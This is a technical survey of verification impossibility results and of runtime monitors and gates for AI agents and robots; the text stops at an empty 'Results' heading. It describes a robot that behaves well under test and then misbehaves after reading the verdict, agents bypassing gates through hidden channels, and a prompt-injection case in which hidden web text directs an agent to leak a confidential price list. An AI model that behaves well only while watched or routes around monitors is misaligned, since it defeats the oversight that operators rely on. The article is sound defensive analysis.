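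Cohen also considered detecting viruses by their behaviour. But a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether this is an attack depends on the source code it is compiling. An observer who sees exactly what the compiler does may therefore still have to judge the program being compiled. This limits what anyone can learn by watching actions, but only when an action's legitimacy depends on what some other program would do.

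These arguments still allow a particular virus to be detected. Cohen describes one that marks infected files with 1234567 in the first line, so a scanner can find it by looking for that number. An attacker who knows this can change the number, and the defender can then update the scanner. Cohen expected the balance between viruses and defences to keep shifting, with neither side winning permanently. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), concludes that defence is infeasible in large classes of systems. In response, *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) poses a different problem, a form of risk assessment for security hazards that is decidable for a large class of program behaviours.

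#### The robot that waits for its verdict

The second theorem in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's 2022 follow-up concerns a verifier that can test the robot as well as read its program. The verifier chooses the situations the robot meets, observes its responses for a finite time, and then outputs a verdict on whether the robot satisfies P in all its possible runs. The robot can detect when the verifier has finished and can read the verdict.

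The robot behaves well during the test. If the verdict is "yes", it switches to behaviour that can violate P, and if the verdict is "no", it keeps behaving well. The verifier can read this plan in the robot's program but still can't give a correct verdict, because the robot responds to each verdict with behaviour that makes that verdict wrong.

The proof has a possible gap. Suppose the verifier answers "no" after one test but would have answered "yes" after a different one. The robot behaves well after the "no", but it would have misbehaved after the "yes". Since P must hold in all possible runs, the robot violates P, so "no" was the right answer. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen close the gap by requiring the verifier to be consistent, so that if it answers "no" after one test, it must answer "no" after every other test.

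They concede that this requirement is "quite strong". It would be for a real tester, since a fault may appear only in situations the tester didn't try. But a given program either satisfies P or doesn't, so a verifier that is always right must give the same answer after every test. The theorem therefore doesn't need consistency as a separate assumption.

This argument needs the verifier to be deterministic. Suppose that, for this robot, the verifier randomly answers "no" 99.9% of the time and "yes" the rest. The robot would then misbehave in some possible runs, so "no" would be the correct answer, and the verifier would be right 99.9% of the time.

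The robot only has to receive the verdict and change its behaviour in response, so it doesn't need unlimited memory. If the robot couldn't access the verdict, this proof would no longer work, but the reduction from halting would still rule out algorithmic verifiers for robots with enough computing power.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results also rule out an "ethical governor" that keeps a robot from acting unethically while it operates. This doesn't follow, because the verifier in their theorem stops after giving its verdict, whereas a governor would still be running when the robot changed its behaviour.

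### What abstaining changes

The checkers discussed so far had to give an answer for every input. Pérez-Acle considers checkers that may never answer. Such a checker approves a program only when it finds a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a fixed verification procedure accepts. The checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe program, even if it sometimes searches forever without approving a safe one.

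Proposition 3.10 shows that a sound checker must fail to approve some harmless program. Suppose the code of its verification procedure is n bits long and opening the safe is forbidden. A program q goes through all possible certificates one by one and opens the safe if it finds one that would get q itself approved.

If the checker approved q, a certificate would exist, q would find it and open the safe, and the checker would have approved an unsafe program. A sound checker therefore never approves q, so the search never ends, q never opens the safe, and q is safe. The checker has failed to approve a safe program, but it has produced no false result, and there is no contradiction.

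The length of q is n + O(1), or n bits plus a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the checker, because q consists of the verification procedure, a short search loop, and the standard machinery that gives a program access to its own code. A checker with a million bits of code therefore misses a safe program of roughly a million bits, which shows that the programs it misses are not all impossibly large. Pérez-Acle built q for each of four sound checkers. In the simulations, no checker approved its q, and q never acted.

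Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can work out that q is safe and add it to the approved list. But the extended checker misses its own, slightly longer version of q. Every sound checker misses infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding them all to the list would give a procedure that confirms every safe program, which is impossible.

For a gatekeeper, this is a much milder result than a wrong verdict. It can refuse whatever it can't approve, though it then turns away some harmless programs. The program q is also useless, since it only searches for its own certificate. A useful program with the same search attached would also be safe but unapproved, but a programmer who wanted approval could leave the search out.

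### Comparing the results

| Result | What the checker judges | What the agent needs access to | Memory assumed | What the proof rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, Theorem 1 (2021) | One robot's behaviour over its whole future | Nothing from the checker | Unlimited | Algorithms that always answer correctly |
| Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, Theorem 2 (2021) | The next message from one robot to another | The checker's answers, and the target's program, state and situation | Limited by the size of the program and situation | Any deterministic checker cheap enough for a robot to use |
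| Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, Theorem 1 (2022) | One robot's behaviour over its whole future | Nothing from the checker | Unlimited, in the robot or an outside computer | Algorithms that always answer correctly |
| Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, Theorem 2 (2022) | The same, after a finite test | The verifier's progress and verdict | Enough to register the verdict | Any deterministic verifier that always answers correctly |
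| Englert and colleagues | Whether software ever executes a given instruction, on any input | Nothing from the checker | No overall limit, because inputs can have any length | Algorithms that always answer correctly |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Whether a program harms humans on a given input | Nothing from the checker | Unlimited | Algorithms that always answer correctly |
| Cohen | Whether a program is a virus, from its code | The detector and the program's own code | Enough to run the detector | Any detector that programs can call |
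| Pérez-Acle, Proposition 3.10 | Whether a program is safe, from its code | The checker's verification procedure and the program's own code | Unlimited | Sound checkers that approve every safe program, even if they may stay silent on others |

Hiding the checker and limiting the agents' memory therefore block different proofs. Hiding the checker makes it hard to build program A, the contradictory virus or the robot that waits for the checker's result. It doesn't prevent anyone from building a robot that behaves well until M stops. Limiting memory and input length makes the reductions fail, because a machine with limited memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state. But program A still works within such a limit if it can call the checker.

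### Can anyone verify that an AI system is aligned?

Several 2026 papers use undecidability to argue that nobody can verify important properties of advanced AI. Two of them concern alignment, the aim of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values.

#### From all programs to one system

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether an algorithm can determine if an AGI, a hypothetical AI system with general intelligence, satisfies a safety property. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can answer this for every program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that any non-trivial alignment property is undecidable for an AGI that can run arbitrary computations.

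This follows if the verifier has to work for every possible AGI, but not if it has to work for only one particular system, which may have a safety proof even though no method finds such proofs for all safe systems. People who want to deploy a system need an answer about that system, and they can choose to build one that is easier to analyse.

Theorem 7 of the same paper concerns AI systems that modify themselves by a fixed method. The method makes some safe programs unsafe but does not change the safety status of a program that never produces anything unsafe. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property and appears to be correct.

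Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will be safe after its next modification, and that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing.

A small example shows that neither conclusion follows. Call a program safe if it outputs a number other than 7, and let each modification add one to its output. A program that outputs 6 is safe now but not after the next modification, and a program that never outputs anything is unsafe before and after, so the conditions of Theorem 7 hold. But a program known to be safe must output something, so an observer can find out whether it will still be safe after the next modification by running it, adding one and checking whether the result is 7. A program that outputs 8 will then output 9, 10, 11 and so on. Its behaviour changes with every modification,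 but it is easy to prove that it will always be safe.

Theorem 7 still holds in this example because nobody can decide, for every program, whether it will ever output 6 or 7. The difficulty comes from programs that may never output anything, which are exactly the programs that "known to be safe" excludes.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AGI couldn't supervise the first. A supervisor capable of auditing an AGI would have to be an AGI too, so it would also need to be verified, and so on without end. But checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a small, well-understood program could check a safety proof that a far more capable system had produced. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend requiring manufacturers of intelligent machines to supply computer-checkable proofs that their software meets its specification. Proposition 3.10 means that some safe systems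 will never pass such a check, but a supervisor that rejects those systems doesn't have to be an AGI, so this argument doesn't show that it needs a supervisor of its own.

#### When the property has a resource limit

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no computable procedure can reliably certify that a system is an AGI. The claim is about intelligence, not alignment, but the argument uses Rice's theorem in a similar way. Majumdar defines an AGI as a system that performs well enough on tasks from a stated distribution, within stated limits on computation, memory and time.

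Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover a property that involves a time limit. The theorem applies to properties that depend only on the answers a program gives, and two programs that give the same answers may differ in whether they meet the limit. The usual proof also builds a program that simulates M for as long as M runs, which would exceed any fixed limit.

The conclusion could still be true if there are infinitely many tasks, because a question can be undecidable even when every run is short, as with the railway software. If there are finitely many tasks and each must end by a deadline, an examiner could in principle run the system on all of them. Even with infinitely many tasks, an examiner who can compute the distribution and score each task could estimate the system's average score as closely as desired, so only a system exactly at the pass mark might remain undecided.

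#### From programs to actions

Großmann (2026) uses these results more cautiously in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He cites proofs that verifying alignment is undecidable for systems that can run arbitrary computations, and computationally hard even for simpler neural networks. He correctly describes them as worst-case results that limit the prospect of a general verification procedure.

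The paper also claims that it is generally infeasible to construct a system that reliably meets an alignment target in open-ended conditions. The verification theorems don't support this claim, because a designer can write a program together with a proof that it is safe, without having to judge arbitrary programs. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say their own theorems underline the need for AI systems that are correct by construction. Großmann has other reasons for doubt that don't depend on undecidability, such as the difficulty of stating human values precisely and the risk that training rewards an imperfect substitute for them.

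Großmann also argues that monitoring an AI system in operation can't reliably detect harm, and cites Alfonseca and colleagues as having shown that it is undecidable "at runtime" whether an action will cause harm. Their theorem doesn't show this, because Harm(R, D) receives a program and an input before the program runs and must predict the effects of the whole run. HaltHarm is hard to judge only because it may be unknown whether T will stop. By the time HaltHarm is about to harm somebody, T has already stopped, so a monitor that inspects the proposed action doesn't have to predict whether T will stop.

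## Checking each message before it is delivered

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's proof doesn't apply to a gate that reads each message before delivery, because the agent has already chosen the message by then. Security researchers had largely worked out what such gates can and can't enforce before the proof appeared in 2021.

### The junction with a gate

Suppose again that one robot targets another at the junction and both run program A, but this time the channel between them has a gate. The sender consults whatever checker it can reach, reverses the answer and produces the message "go right". The gate now has the message and the target's situation.

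The 2021 definition of a non-trivial property fixes the verdicts on "go left" and "go right" for every sender and target. "Go right" is therefore illegal no matter how the sender arrived at it, and the gate can look up the verdict in a two-row table.

Program A could make the prediction module wrong because the module's answer depended on the sender's program. For these two messages, a gate needs only a function V(m, Z) of the message m and the situation Z, so the sender's program is not an input. Program A can call V any number of times before it sends a message. If V returns that "go right" is illegal and program A sends "go right" anyway, V is still correct, because the traffic code determines whether the message is legal and sending the message does not change the code.

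This argument is an inference from van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's definitions, not one of their theorems, and it covers only the two messages in the definition. To judge other messages, the gate may need further facts, such as whether the target is an ambulance. A gate avoids the impossibility only if it can compute the verdict from the message, the history and the available facts. It may not be able to do this for properties that call for judgement, such as "ethical".

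An agent could also put the self-reference into the message, but this doesn't create a contradiction. Suppose A sends "turn right if the gate delivers this message, and otherwise turn left", where turning right is illegal. The message incites an illegal turn only if the gate delivers it. The gate only has to decide what the message would tell the recipient to do if delivered, so it blocks the message because the answer is "turn right".

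### Waiting instead of predicting

The same idea works for properties that are undecidable before the program runs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give the example of a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever do this. A monitor can still enforce the rule by letting the program run, "waiting until a prohibited event is about to occur", and then stepping in.

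They compare the monitor with an examiner who accepts or rejects each program before it runs. The examiner can enforce exactly the decidable properties. One is "stops within 100 steps", because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time and the examiner can try every possible input of that length. Monitors can also enforce some undecidable properties, but only those for which a search through a program's possible runs will eventually find a violation if there is one. The monitor needs only a test that always finishes when applied to the finite history of the current run, so it never has to complete this search.

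Monitors in this model must predict one step ahead to catch an action before it happens, which is a finite calculation. A gate that checks messages doesn't need to predict anything, because the agent gives it the finished message.

An examiner rejects an agent before it starts work, whereas a gate may intervene very late and leave a half-finished job that somebody has to undo. Nobody can determine for every agent whether the gate will ever interrupt it, because that is the original undecidable question. A gate can therefore guarantee that no illegal message gets through, but not that the agent will finish its deliveries.

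### Why gates enforce only safety properties

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of the current run and can only stop the program. His answer was that every such rule is a safety property. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor sees one run at a time, so the rule must sort individual runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
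2. The program might stop at any moment. If a prefix would be unacceptable as a complete run, the monitor must forbid it, even if some continuation would have put things right.
3. The monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps, so every unacceptable run must have an unacceptable prefix.

Together, these conditions describe a safety property. One of Schneider's examples is "no message after reading a file", which a monitor with two states can enforce. The monitor starts in a state where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, where it allows everything except sending messages.

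In another example, a customer pays for a service. After the payment, a monitor can block every action by the provider except serving that customer. It can't make the provider serve the customer, because the provider may never act. "Every payment leads to service" is a liveness property, and no finite history violates it.

Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, a monitor can't enforce "nobody waits more than ten seconds for the resource" because it can't stop time from passing. If the limit is ten execution steps instead, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program.

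These monitors combine easily. If one gate enforces the traffic code and another enforces a privacy rule, a message that passes both complies with both. When a rule is hard to check, a gate can instead enforce a stricter rule that is easier to check, although it will then block some harmless messages.

### Holding messages back

A gate that can delay messages has more options than one that can only stop the agent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied "edit automata", which can suppress an agent's actions and insert actions on its behalf. They require a good enforcer to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a compliant agent's behaviour unchanged.

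An edit automaton can suppress a series of actions while letting the agent continue as if they had happened. Once the whole series is acceptable, the automaton releases it. Database transactions work similarly, in that either all the changes take effect or none do.

This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, provided that an algorithm can check finite runs and that doing nothing is acceptable. In a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are acceptable. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "an agent that does anything must eventually record an audit". To enforce this one, the automaton holds back everything until the agent records the audit, and releases nothing if the agent never does.

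"Every resource that an agent opens, it eventually closes" is not a renewal property. An agent might open resource 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2 and so on forever. It eventually closes every resource, but after the first step at least one is always open, so the automaton would never have an acceptable series to release.

The method also assumes that the automaton can make an action appear to have happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for email. If an agent needs to see the reply before it continues, the automaton has to send the message and can't take it back.

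Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, builds this limit into a theory of gates for AI agents that send email, move money and call other software. Ray's gate decides on each action before it takes effect, using the proposed action and the history of actions that have already taken effect. It may allow the action, block it or substitute another. As long as the gate has correct answers to the factual questions in its rules, it can soundly and transparently enforce a rule if and only if two conditions hold:

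- the rule is a safety property that at least one run satisfies;
- an algorithm can decide whether any given finite history is still acceptable.

Ray's Theorem 1 is a version of this result for gates that a particular kind of automaton can implement. Allowing a gate to make substitutions doesn't enlarge the class of rules it can enforce.

Edit automata can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", but Ray's gates cannot. An edit automaton holds each payment until the agent confirms it, then releases both. Ray's gate must allow or block the payment when the agent proposes it. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it breaks transparency when the agent would have confirmed it next. The edit automaton loses its advantage if the agent can confirm only after receiving a receipt, because the receipt doesn't exist until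 the payment goes through.

Ray's guarantee of soundness covers every possible stream of proposals, including one from an agent that studies the gate's past decisions and adapts to them. The gate checks each proposal in turn. This matters because, in the 2022 follow-up, a robot defeated the verifier by waiting for its verdict and then misbehaving.

### Checking the rulebook

Undecidability arises again when someone analyses the rules themselves, for example to find out before installing a rulebook whether it can ever block anything. Ray calls a policy non-trivial if it rules out at least one finite behaviour, which differs from the definitions in the robot theorems.

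If rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, Ray proves that no algorithm can decide for every rulebook whether its rules ever forbid anything. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. An author can therefore write rules that imitate a machine M and forbid an action exactly when M stops, so deciding whether those rules ever forbid anything would solve the halting problem.

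The gate still works with such a rulebook. For each proposed action, it updates two numbers and checks whether the action is forbidden at that moment. However, whether the action will ever be forbidden is undecidable.

The question becomes decidable if counters never go down, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and rules about different recipients keep separate records. Ray shows that the problem is then in PSPACE, meaning that an algorithm can always solve it with memory bounded by a polynomial in the length of the rulebook, although it may take a very long time.

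Suppose a rule limits payments to 500 euros per recipient per day. The analysis can treat all totals above 500 as one value, because they all break the rule. It also needs to follow only one recipient at a time, since any breach involves a particular recipient. These two simplifications turn an infinite search into a finite one. The class also covers "log in before opening a file" and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission", so an author can write many ordinary rules that can still be analysed.

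### When blocking breaks a rule

Blocking a message can also break a rule. Suppose the traffic code also requires robots to answer a request for directions within ten seconds. B asks A for directions, and A proposes "go right". If the gate delivers this answer, A has incited an illegal turn, but if the gate blocks it and A has no legal alternative to offer, A misses the deadline.

Hamlen and colleagues conclude that a monitor enforces a rule only if its own interventions also obey the rule. For example, a monitor that can intervene only by ending a program can't enforce "no program may end" or "every program must record its results before it ends", because its intervention would break the rule.

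Ray's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a blocked action has no effect and by leaving delays and retries out of the model. At the junction, the gate could replace "go right" with "go left", but this works only because the gate has a legal answer. In a less familiar situation, finding one might be as hard as the agent's own task.

Blocking can also change what an agent does next. Ray ran a language-model agent on 389 tasks in which it might meet malicious instructions, once with a gate and once without. The gate used another language model to judge each proposed action. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks, and only with the gate in five. Recordings of an agent running without a gate may therefore not show how well the gate will work. The five cases don't contradict the theorem, because the judge could make mistakes.

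### When legality depends on the future

Whether a message is true or legal sometimes depends on what the sender does later. Hamlen and colleagues give an example that fits robots well. Suppose a dispatcher assigns a shared loading bay to one robot at a time. When robot A reports "I have finished with the bay", the dispatcher assigns it to robot B. The dispatcher cannot keep A out afterwards, so A may send this report only if it will not use the bay again without permission.

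There are two ways to write the rule for a gate:

- **Block the report if A might use the bay again.** This would prevent a collision, but the gate would have to predict A's behaviour. A could send the report, simulate a machine M, and return to the bay if M stops. No algorithm can decide this for every A.
- **Report a violation if A uses the bay after sending the report.** This is easy to check, but by then B may already be in the bay.

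Both rules reject the same programs, since a program that might return to the bay does so in some run. They differ in when the violation becomes visible. Schneider's original conditions don't distinguish between them, and Hamlen and colleagues corrected his account partly for this reason.

The gate's advantage over prediction therefore depends on whether the rule refers to later actions. "Go right" is illegal at the junction whatever happens next, so inspecting the message is enough. Inspection can't settle whether "I have finished" is legal, because that depends on what A does later. The practical remedy is to make the later action pass through a gate too. For example, if the dispatcher could lock the bay, it would no longer matter whether A's report was sincere.

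### When the message contains a program

A similar difficulty arises when A sends B a program and asks B to run it. If the message is legal only when the program will never do anything forbidden, the gate has to predict the program's behavior, and by Rice's theorem no gate can do this correctly for every program. The gate could block all programs, but software agents often need to run them.

Another option is to run the program while holding back its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that does this for AI agents that issue commands to a computer. Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and records its requests to the operating system. Outgoing network requests must pass through a proxy. If everything the command does complies with the policy, Tether makes the file changes permanent; otherwise it discards them. Tether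 applies the same changes it inspected, so it doesn't need to predict what a second run would do.

The verdict also depends on earlier actions. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then repeats the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because it labels the inventory as sensitive and passes that label on to every copy.

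If a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes that information may have passed between them. It doesn't try to determine whether confidential data influenced the second file. This rule is stricter than one that forbids only actual leaks, but it is easier to check. Schneider had noted that information flow isn't a property of individual runs, since it depends on what the program would have written if the data had been different, and that monitors can prevent it only by enforcing a stricter rule.

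Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs from two collections of coding tasks. Among the runs whose actions Tether could trace, it blocked every attack. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. These are good results for a single policy covering all tasks, but they exclude attacks that Tether couldn't trace and attacks that broke no rule about files, privileges or networks.

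Hamlen and colleagues show that changing a program can sometimes enforce a rule that no monitor can. Suppose a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist. No procedure can confirm every program that breaks this rule. But an administrator can change the program so that its directory listings never show the file. The change prevents the program from reacting to the file and doesn't affect its behavior if it would have ignored the file anyway, so the administrator doesn't need to know whether the original program broke the rule.

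### Actions that bypass the gate

All these guarantees assume that every relevant action passes through the gate. If A can't send "go right" by radio, it might flash its right indicator, and B might understand the signal. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send messages, some obvious and others hidden. The rule against sending has to cover them all. The agent must also be unable to alter the gate or the record of past events that the gate relies on.

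Tether's untraced channels include background services and database queries. Sistla and colleagues say Tether can detect interactions through them at the boundary and block them, which keeps the guarantee but also stops legitimate work that uses the same services.

Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory to allow for actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent, such as the passing of time. A monitor can still enforce some rules about these actions by blocking another action before the rule is broken. For example, it can't stop a permit from expiring, but it can refuse to deliver any message that relies on an expired permit. If there is no such action to block, the monitor can only observe and report the violation.

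### What a monitor can conclude by watching

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes enforcement from passive verification. In enforcement, a monitor stands between a system and its surroundings and changes what gets through. In passive verification, the monitor only reports what it finds. A passive monitor can be useful for rules that no gate can enforce, such as a rule that B must answer a request. It can't make B answer, but it can report that B has answered.

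How much a monitor can report depends on the property. Aceto and colleagues rank properties by the best guarantee that any monitor can give, and require every monitor to be sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong verdict. Since a verdict on every run is rarely possible, the table lists the weaker guarantees, each with an example of a property that doesn't qualify for a stronger one.

| Guarantee | What the monitor can do | Example |
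|---|---|---|
| Partially complete | Detect every violation, or detect every satisfaction | "A never sends the key to an outsider" |
| Persistently informative | Still reach a verdict on some continuation, whatever has happened so far | "No failure ever occurs, and success eventually comes" |
| Informative | Reach a verdict on at least one run | "A first asks a question and B eventually answers, or A first subscribes and B sends updates infinitely often" |
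| Sound only | Avoid wrong verdicts, but never reach a verdict | "B sends updates infinitely often" |

In the second example, the monitor reports a violation as soon as a failure occurs. It can never report satisfaction, because a failure might still follow, and it can never report a violation for lack of success, because success might still come. A gate could prevent failures by blocking every action that counts as one, if such actions pass through it, but achieving success would still be up to the agent.

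No finite history can determine whether B sends updates infinitely often or only finitely often. The same limit applies to "B answers every request" in a run that never ends.

The third example is adapted from *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021). If A begins with a question, the monitor can report satisfaction when B answers. If A begins by subscribing, the monitor can never reach a verdict, and an ordinary monitor would return "unknown" forever. Ferrando and Cardoso build monitors that detect when neither verdict is still possible and then shut down. They illustrate this with a rover inspecting a nuclear facility, where computing power may be scarce. The monitor is a finite-state machine, so finding the states where no verdict is possible only requires checking which states can still lead to one.

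A monitor that gives up in this way has correctly determined that the property could still be satisfied or violated, and that no finite number of future events will settle which. This is different from failing to solve an undecidable problem.

### The ethical governor

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen claim that their 2022 theorems rule out "ethical governors", citing a design that Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech developed for armed military robots. That design doesn't need to predict the robot's behavior, because it checks each proposed action and can block it before the robot carries it out.

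The governor stands between the part of the robot that chooses a response and the parts that carry it out. Whenever a response involves lethal force, the governor checks it against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and against obligations from the mission's rules of engagement. It permits an attack only if the attack violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. Otherwise, it suppresses the attack and notifies the planning system, which can search for an alternative. If the attack passes these tests, another component searches for a weapon and firing position that would limit collateral damage.

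One rule prohibits attacks near cultural landmarks. To apply it, the governor needs information on what the target is and whether it is close to a landmark. It doesn't need the program that selected the target. Even if a robot running a version of program A predicted the governor's decision and proposed a forbidden attack anyway, the governor would block it.

The design has other weaknesses, none of which comes from undecidability. It assumes that the robot's sensors can distinguish combatants from civilians and estimate how certain that distinction is, which is difficult in a war. Its estimate of collateral damage depends on predicting an attack's physical effects and may be wrong. The governor also treats holding fire as acceptable whenever an attack fails its tests, so it can prevent an unlawful attack but can't make the robot help somebody it has a duty to protect.

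Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's claim does hold for an algorithmic governor that must determine, for every robot with enough computing power, whether the robot will ever choose an unethical action. Arkin's governor does not have to determine this. It only has to recognise each forbidden attack when the robot proposes it, however many the robot proposes.

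## Monitoring conversations among several agents

Some rules concern the order of messages, or who learnt what from whom, so a message that is harmless on its own can break them. To enforce such a rule, a gate has to keep track of the agents' earlier messages.

Suppose robot A wants somebody to carry a parcel. It sends robot B a call for proposals, B makes an offer, and A accepts. An interaction protocol is a rule about who may send which message at each point in a conversation. A monitor can check this one with a small state machine:

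| State | Message allowed | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing under way | A sends B a call for proposals | 1 |
| 1: waiting for an offer | B sends A an offer | 2 |
| 2: waiting for a decision | A sends B an acceptance | 3 |
| 3: agreed | none | – |

In a correct conversation, A's call takes the monitor from state 0 to state 1, B's offer takes it to state 2, and A's acceptance takes it to state 3. In a faulty one, A sends the call and then an acceptance before B has made an offer. The monitor is in state 1, which allows only an offer, so it reports a violation at the second message. If B then makes an offer, the faulty conversation contains the same three kinds of message as the correct one, but in a different order.

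If B never replies, the monitor stays in state 1 and reports nothing, unless the protocol also sets a deadline.

Now suppose A also sends a call to C. The monitor can run one copy of the state machine for each pair of robots, but this isn't enough if A may accept only one offer. If A accepts both, both copies finish correctly, and only a monitor that compares the copies can detect the violation.

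### Trace expressions

Davide Ancona, Angelo Ferrando and Viviana Mascardi, of the University of Genoa, developed a more compact notation for protocols called trace expressions. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which Engelmann and colleagues used for their hospital system, builds on it. An expression describes a set of permitted traces. It can put one pattern after another, offer alternatives, require two patterns at once, repeat a pattern, or let two patterns interleave. It can also contain variables. In simplified form, the parcel protocol becomes:

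```
{ let A, B, p;  call(A, B)  offer(B, A, p)  accept(A, B, p) }*
```

When robot 7 sends a call to robot 12, the monitor sets A to 7 and B to 12, then expects an offer from robot 12 to robot 7. An offer of 5 euros sets p to 5. If robot 7 then accepts a price of 4 euros, the message doesn't match the rest of the expression, and the monitor reports a violation. The star allows the pattern to repeat with new values, so the same expression covers robots that join later.

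In 2017 the Genoa group also published DecAMon, a method that splits a protocol for the whole system into partial protocols for separate monitors. Each monitor follows the conversation from the point of view of some of the agents.

Engelmann and colleagues tested two RML properties in the hospital system. The first applies when a human operator asks an assistant agent to validate a plan for allocating beds. If the assistant returns a result, the operator must respond to it, for example by allocating the beds or declining to, before raising another topic. The second requires an agent that receives a question to answer it before the next message. They explain how each property can be violated and call the results promising, but they don't report the number of conversations, an error rate or the delay, so the paper shows that such a monitor can be built but gives little evidence of how well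 it works.

The second property also looks too strict. Before the assistant answers a validation request, it exchanges messages with two other agents, an optimiser and a validator. If the assistant asked the validator a question during this exchange, a monitor that received every message would report a violation, even though no agent had ignored a question. An expression that allowed conversations between different pairs of agents to interleave would avoid this false alarm.

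### Which events influenced which

A protocol monitor checks who said what and when, but it doesn't record where the information in a message came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate that records this for agents built on language models. FORGE treats the agents as black boxes that may attempt anything, and checks each action that could have outside effects before it happens.

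FORGE doesn't arrange events in a single sequence, because several agents may work at once and the order in a log can be accidental. It uses a happens-before relation, an idea that Leslie Lamport introduced for distributed systems in 1978. The relation has three sources:

- An agent's earlier events happen before its later ones.
- A message happens before anything that an agent produces after receiving it.
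- A call to a tool, such as a request to read a file, happens before its result, and the result happens before anything an agent produces after seeing it.

The relation is also transitive, so if event 1 happens before event 2, and event 2 before event 3, then event 1 happens before event 3. Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other. FORGE stores the happens-before links in a graph, which shows what may have influenced each action.

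The rules are in Datalog, a logical language developed for querying databases. The following policy adapts one from the paper. The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and".

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, D), tainted(D).
secret(E)  :- confidential_input(E).
secret(E)  :- depends_on(E, D), secret(D).
deny(E)    :- email_to_outsider(E), tainted(E), secret(E).
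```

The second and fourth rules are recursive, meaning they use the property they define. They pass a label along a chain of events of any length. The last rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted and confidential material may have influenced it.

#### A leak through two agents

Suppose agent B writes to suppliers and agent A looks after the company's accounts. The following happens:

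1. B opens a supplier's web page. Hidden text on the page tells the reader to obtain the company's price list and email it to the supplier.
2. B asks A for the price list.
3. A opens the price list, which is confidential.
4. A sends the list to B.
5. B proposes an email to the supplier.

Event 3 is confidential input, so it gets the label "secret". Event 4 depends on event 3 and event 5 depends on event 4, so both get the label too. Event 1 is untrusted input, so it gets the label "tainted", which passes through events 2, 3 and 4 to event 5. The email is addressed to an outsider and has both labels, so FORGE blocks it.

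The leak is apparent only when someone connects the two agents' events. A monitor watching only agent A would record a colleague's request, a permitted file access and an internal reply, while one watching only agent B would show that B had never opened a confidential file.

Suppose agent C emails a customer just after event 4, having received nothing from A or B. C's email comes after the secret in the log, but the graph has no link between them, so this policy allows it. A monitor that treated every earlier event in the log as a possible influence on the email would have blocked it.

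FORGE still overestimates influence because it treats whatever a language model writes as dependent on every message the model received as input. If A had opened the price list and replied only "I can't share that", B's email would still have been blocked. An extra link like this prevents some useful work, whereas a missing link could let a leak through.

#### What the guarantee covers

A Datalog query over a finite set of facts always finishes, so the gate can reach a verdict on each proposed action. FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, including language models, and the verdict then depends on those functions finishing too.

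Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never takes effect if the policy denies it, as long as every relevant action passes through the gate and the gate receives correct facts about the events, their dependencies and the identities involved. The code that intercepts actions, the component that records dependencies, and the monitor that applies the policy must therefore be trusted, but the agents don't have to be.

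The guarantee follows almost directly from the design, so in practice it depends on whether its conditions hold. An agent can bypass the gate by opening a raw network connection. If a monitored operation starts several tasks at once and they exchange messages internally, the graph may lack a link when the gate decides.

The policy must also express what its author meant. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written rules into Datalog five times. The same model judged which actions the written rules allowed, and each translation agreed with it on every decision recorded during development. In 15 new simulations per translation, two translations scored 100%, the same as the handwritten policy, but the worst scored 67%. Most failures came from rules that refused legitimate cancellations. In the one set of recordings that the paper describes, the judge had called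 every proposed cancellation a violation, so a rule that refused all cancellations matched the judge's decisions.

#### Results

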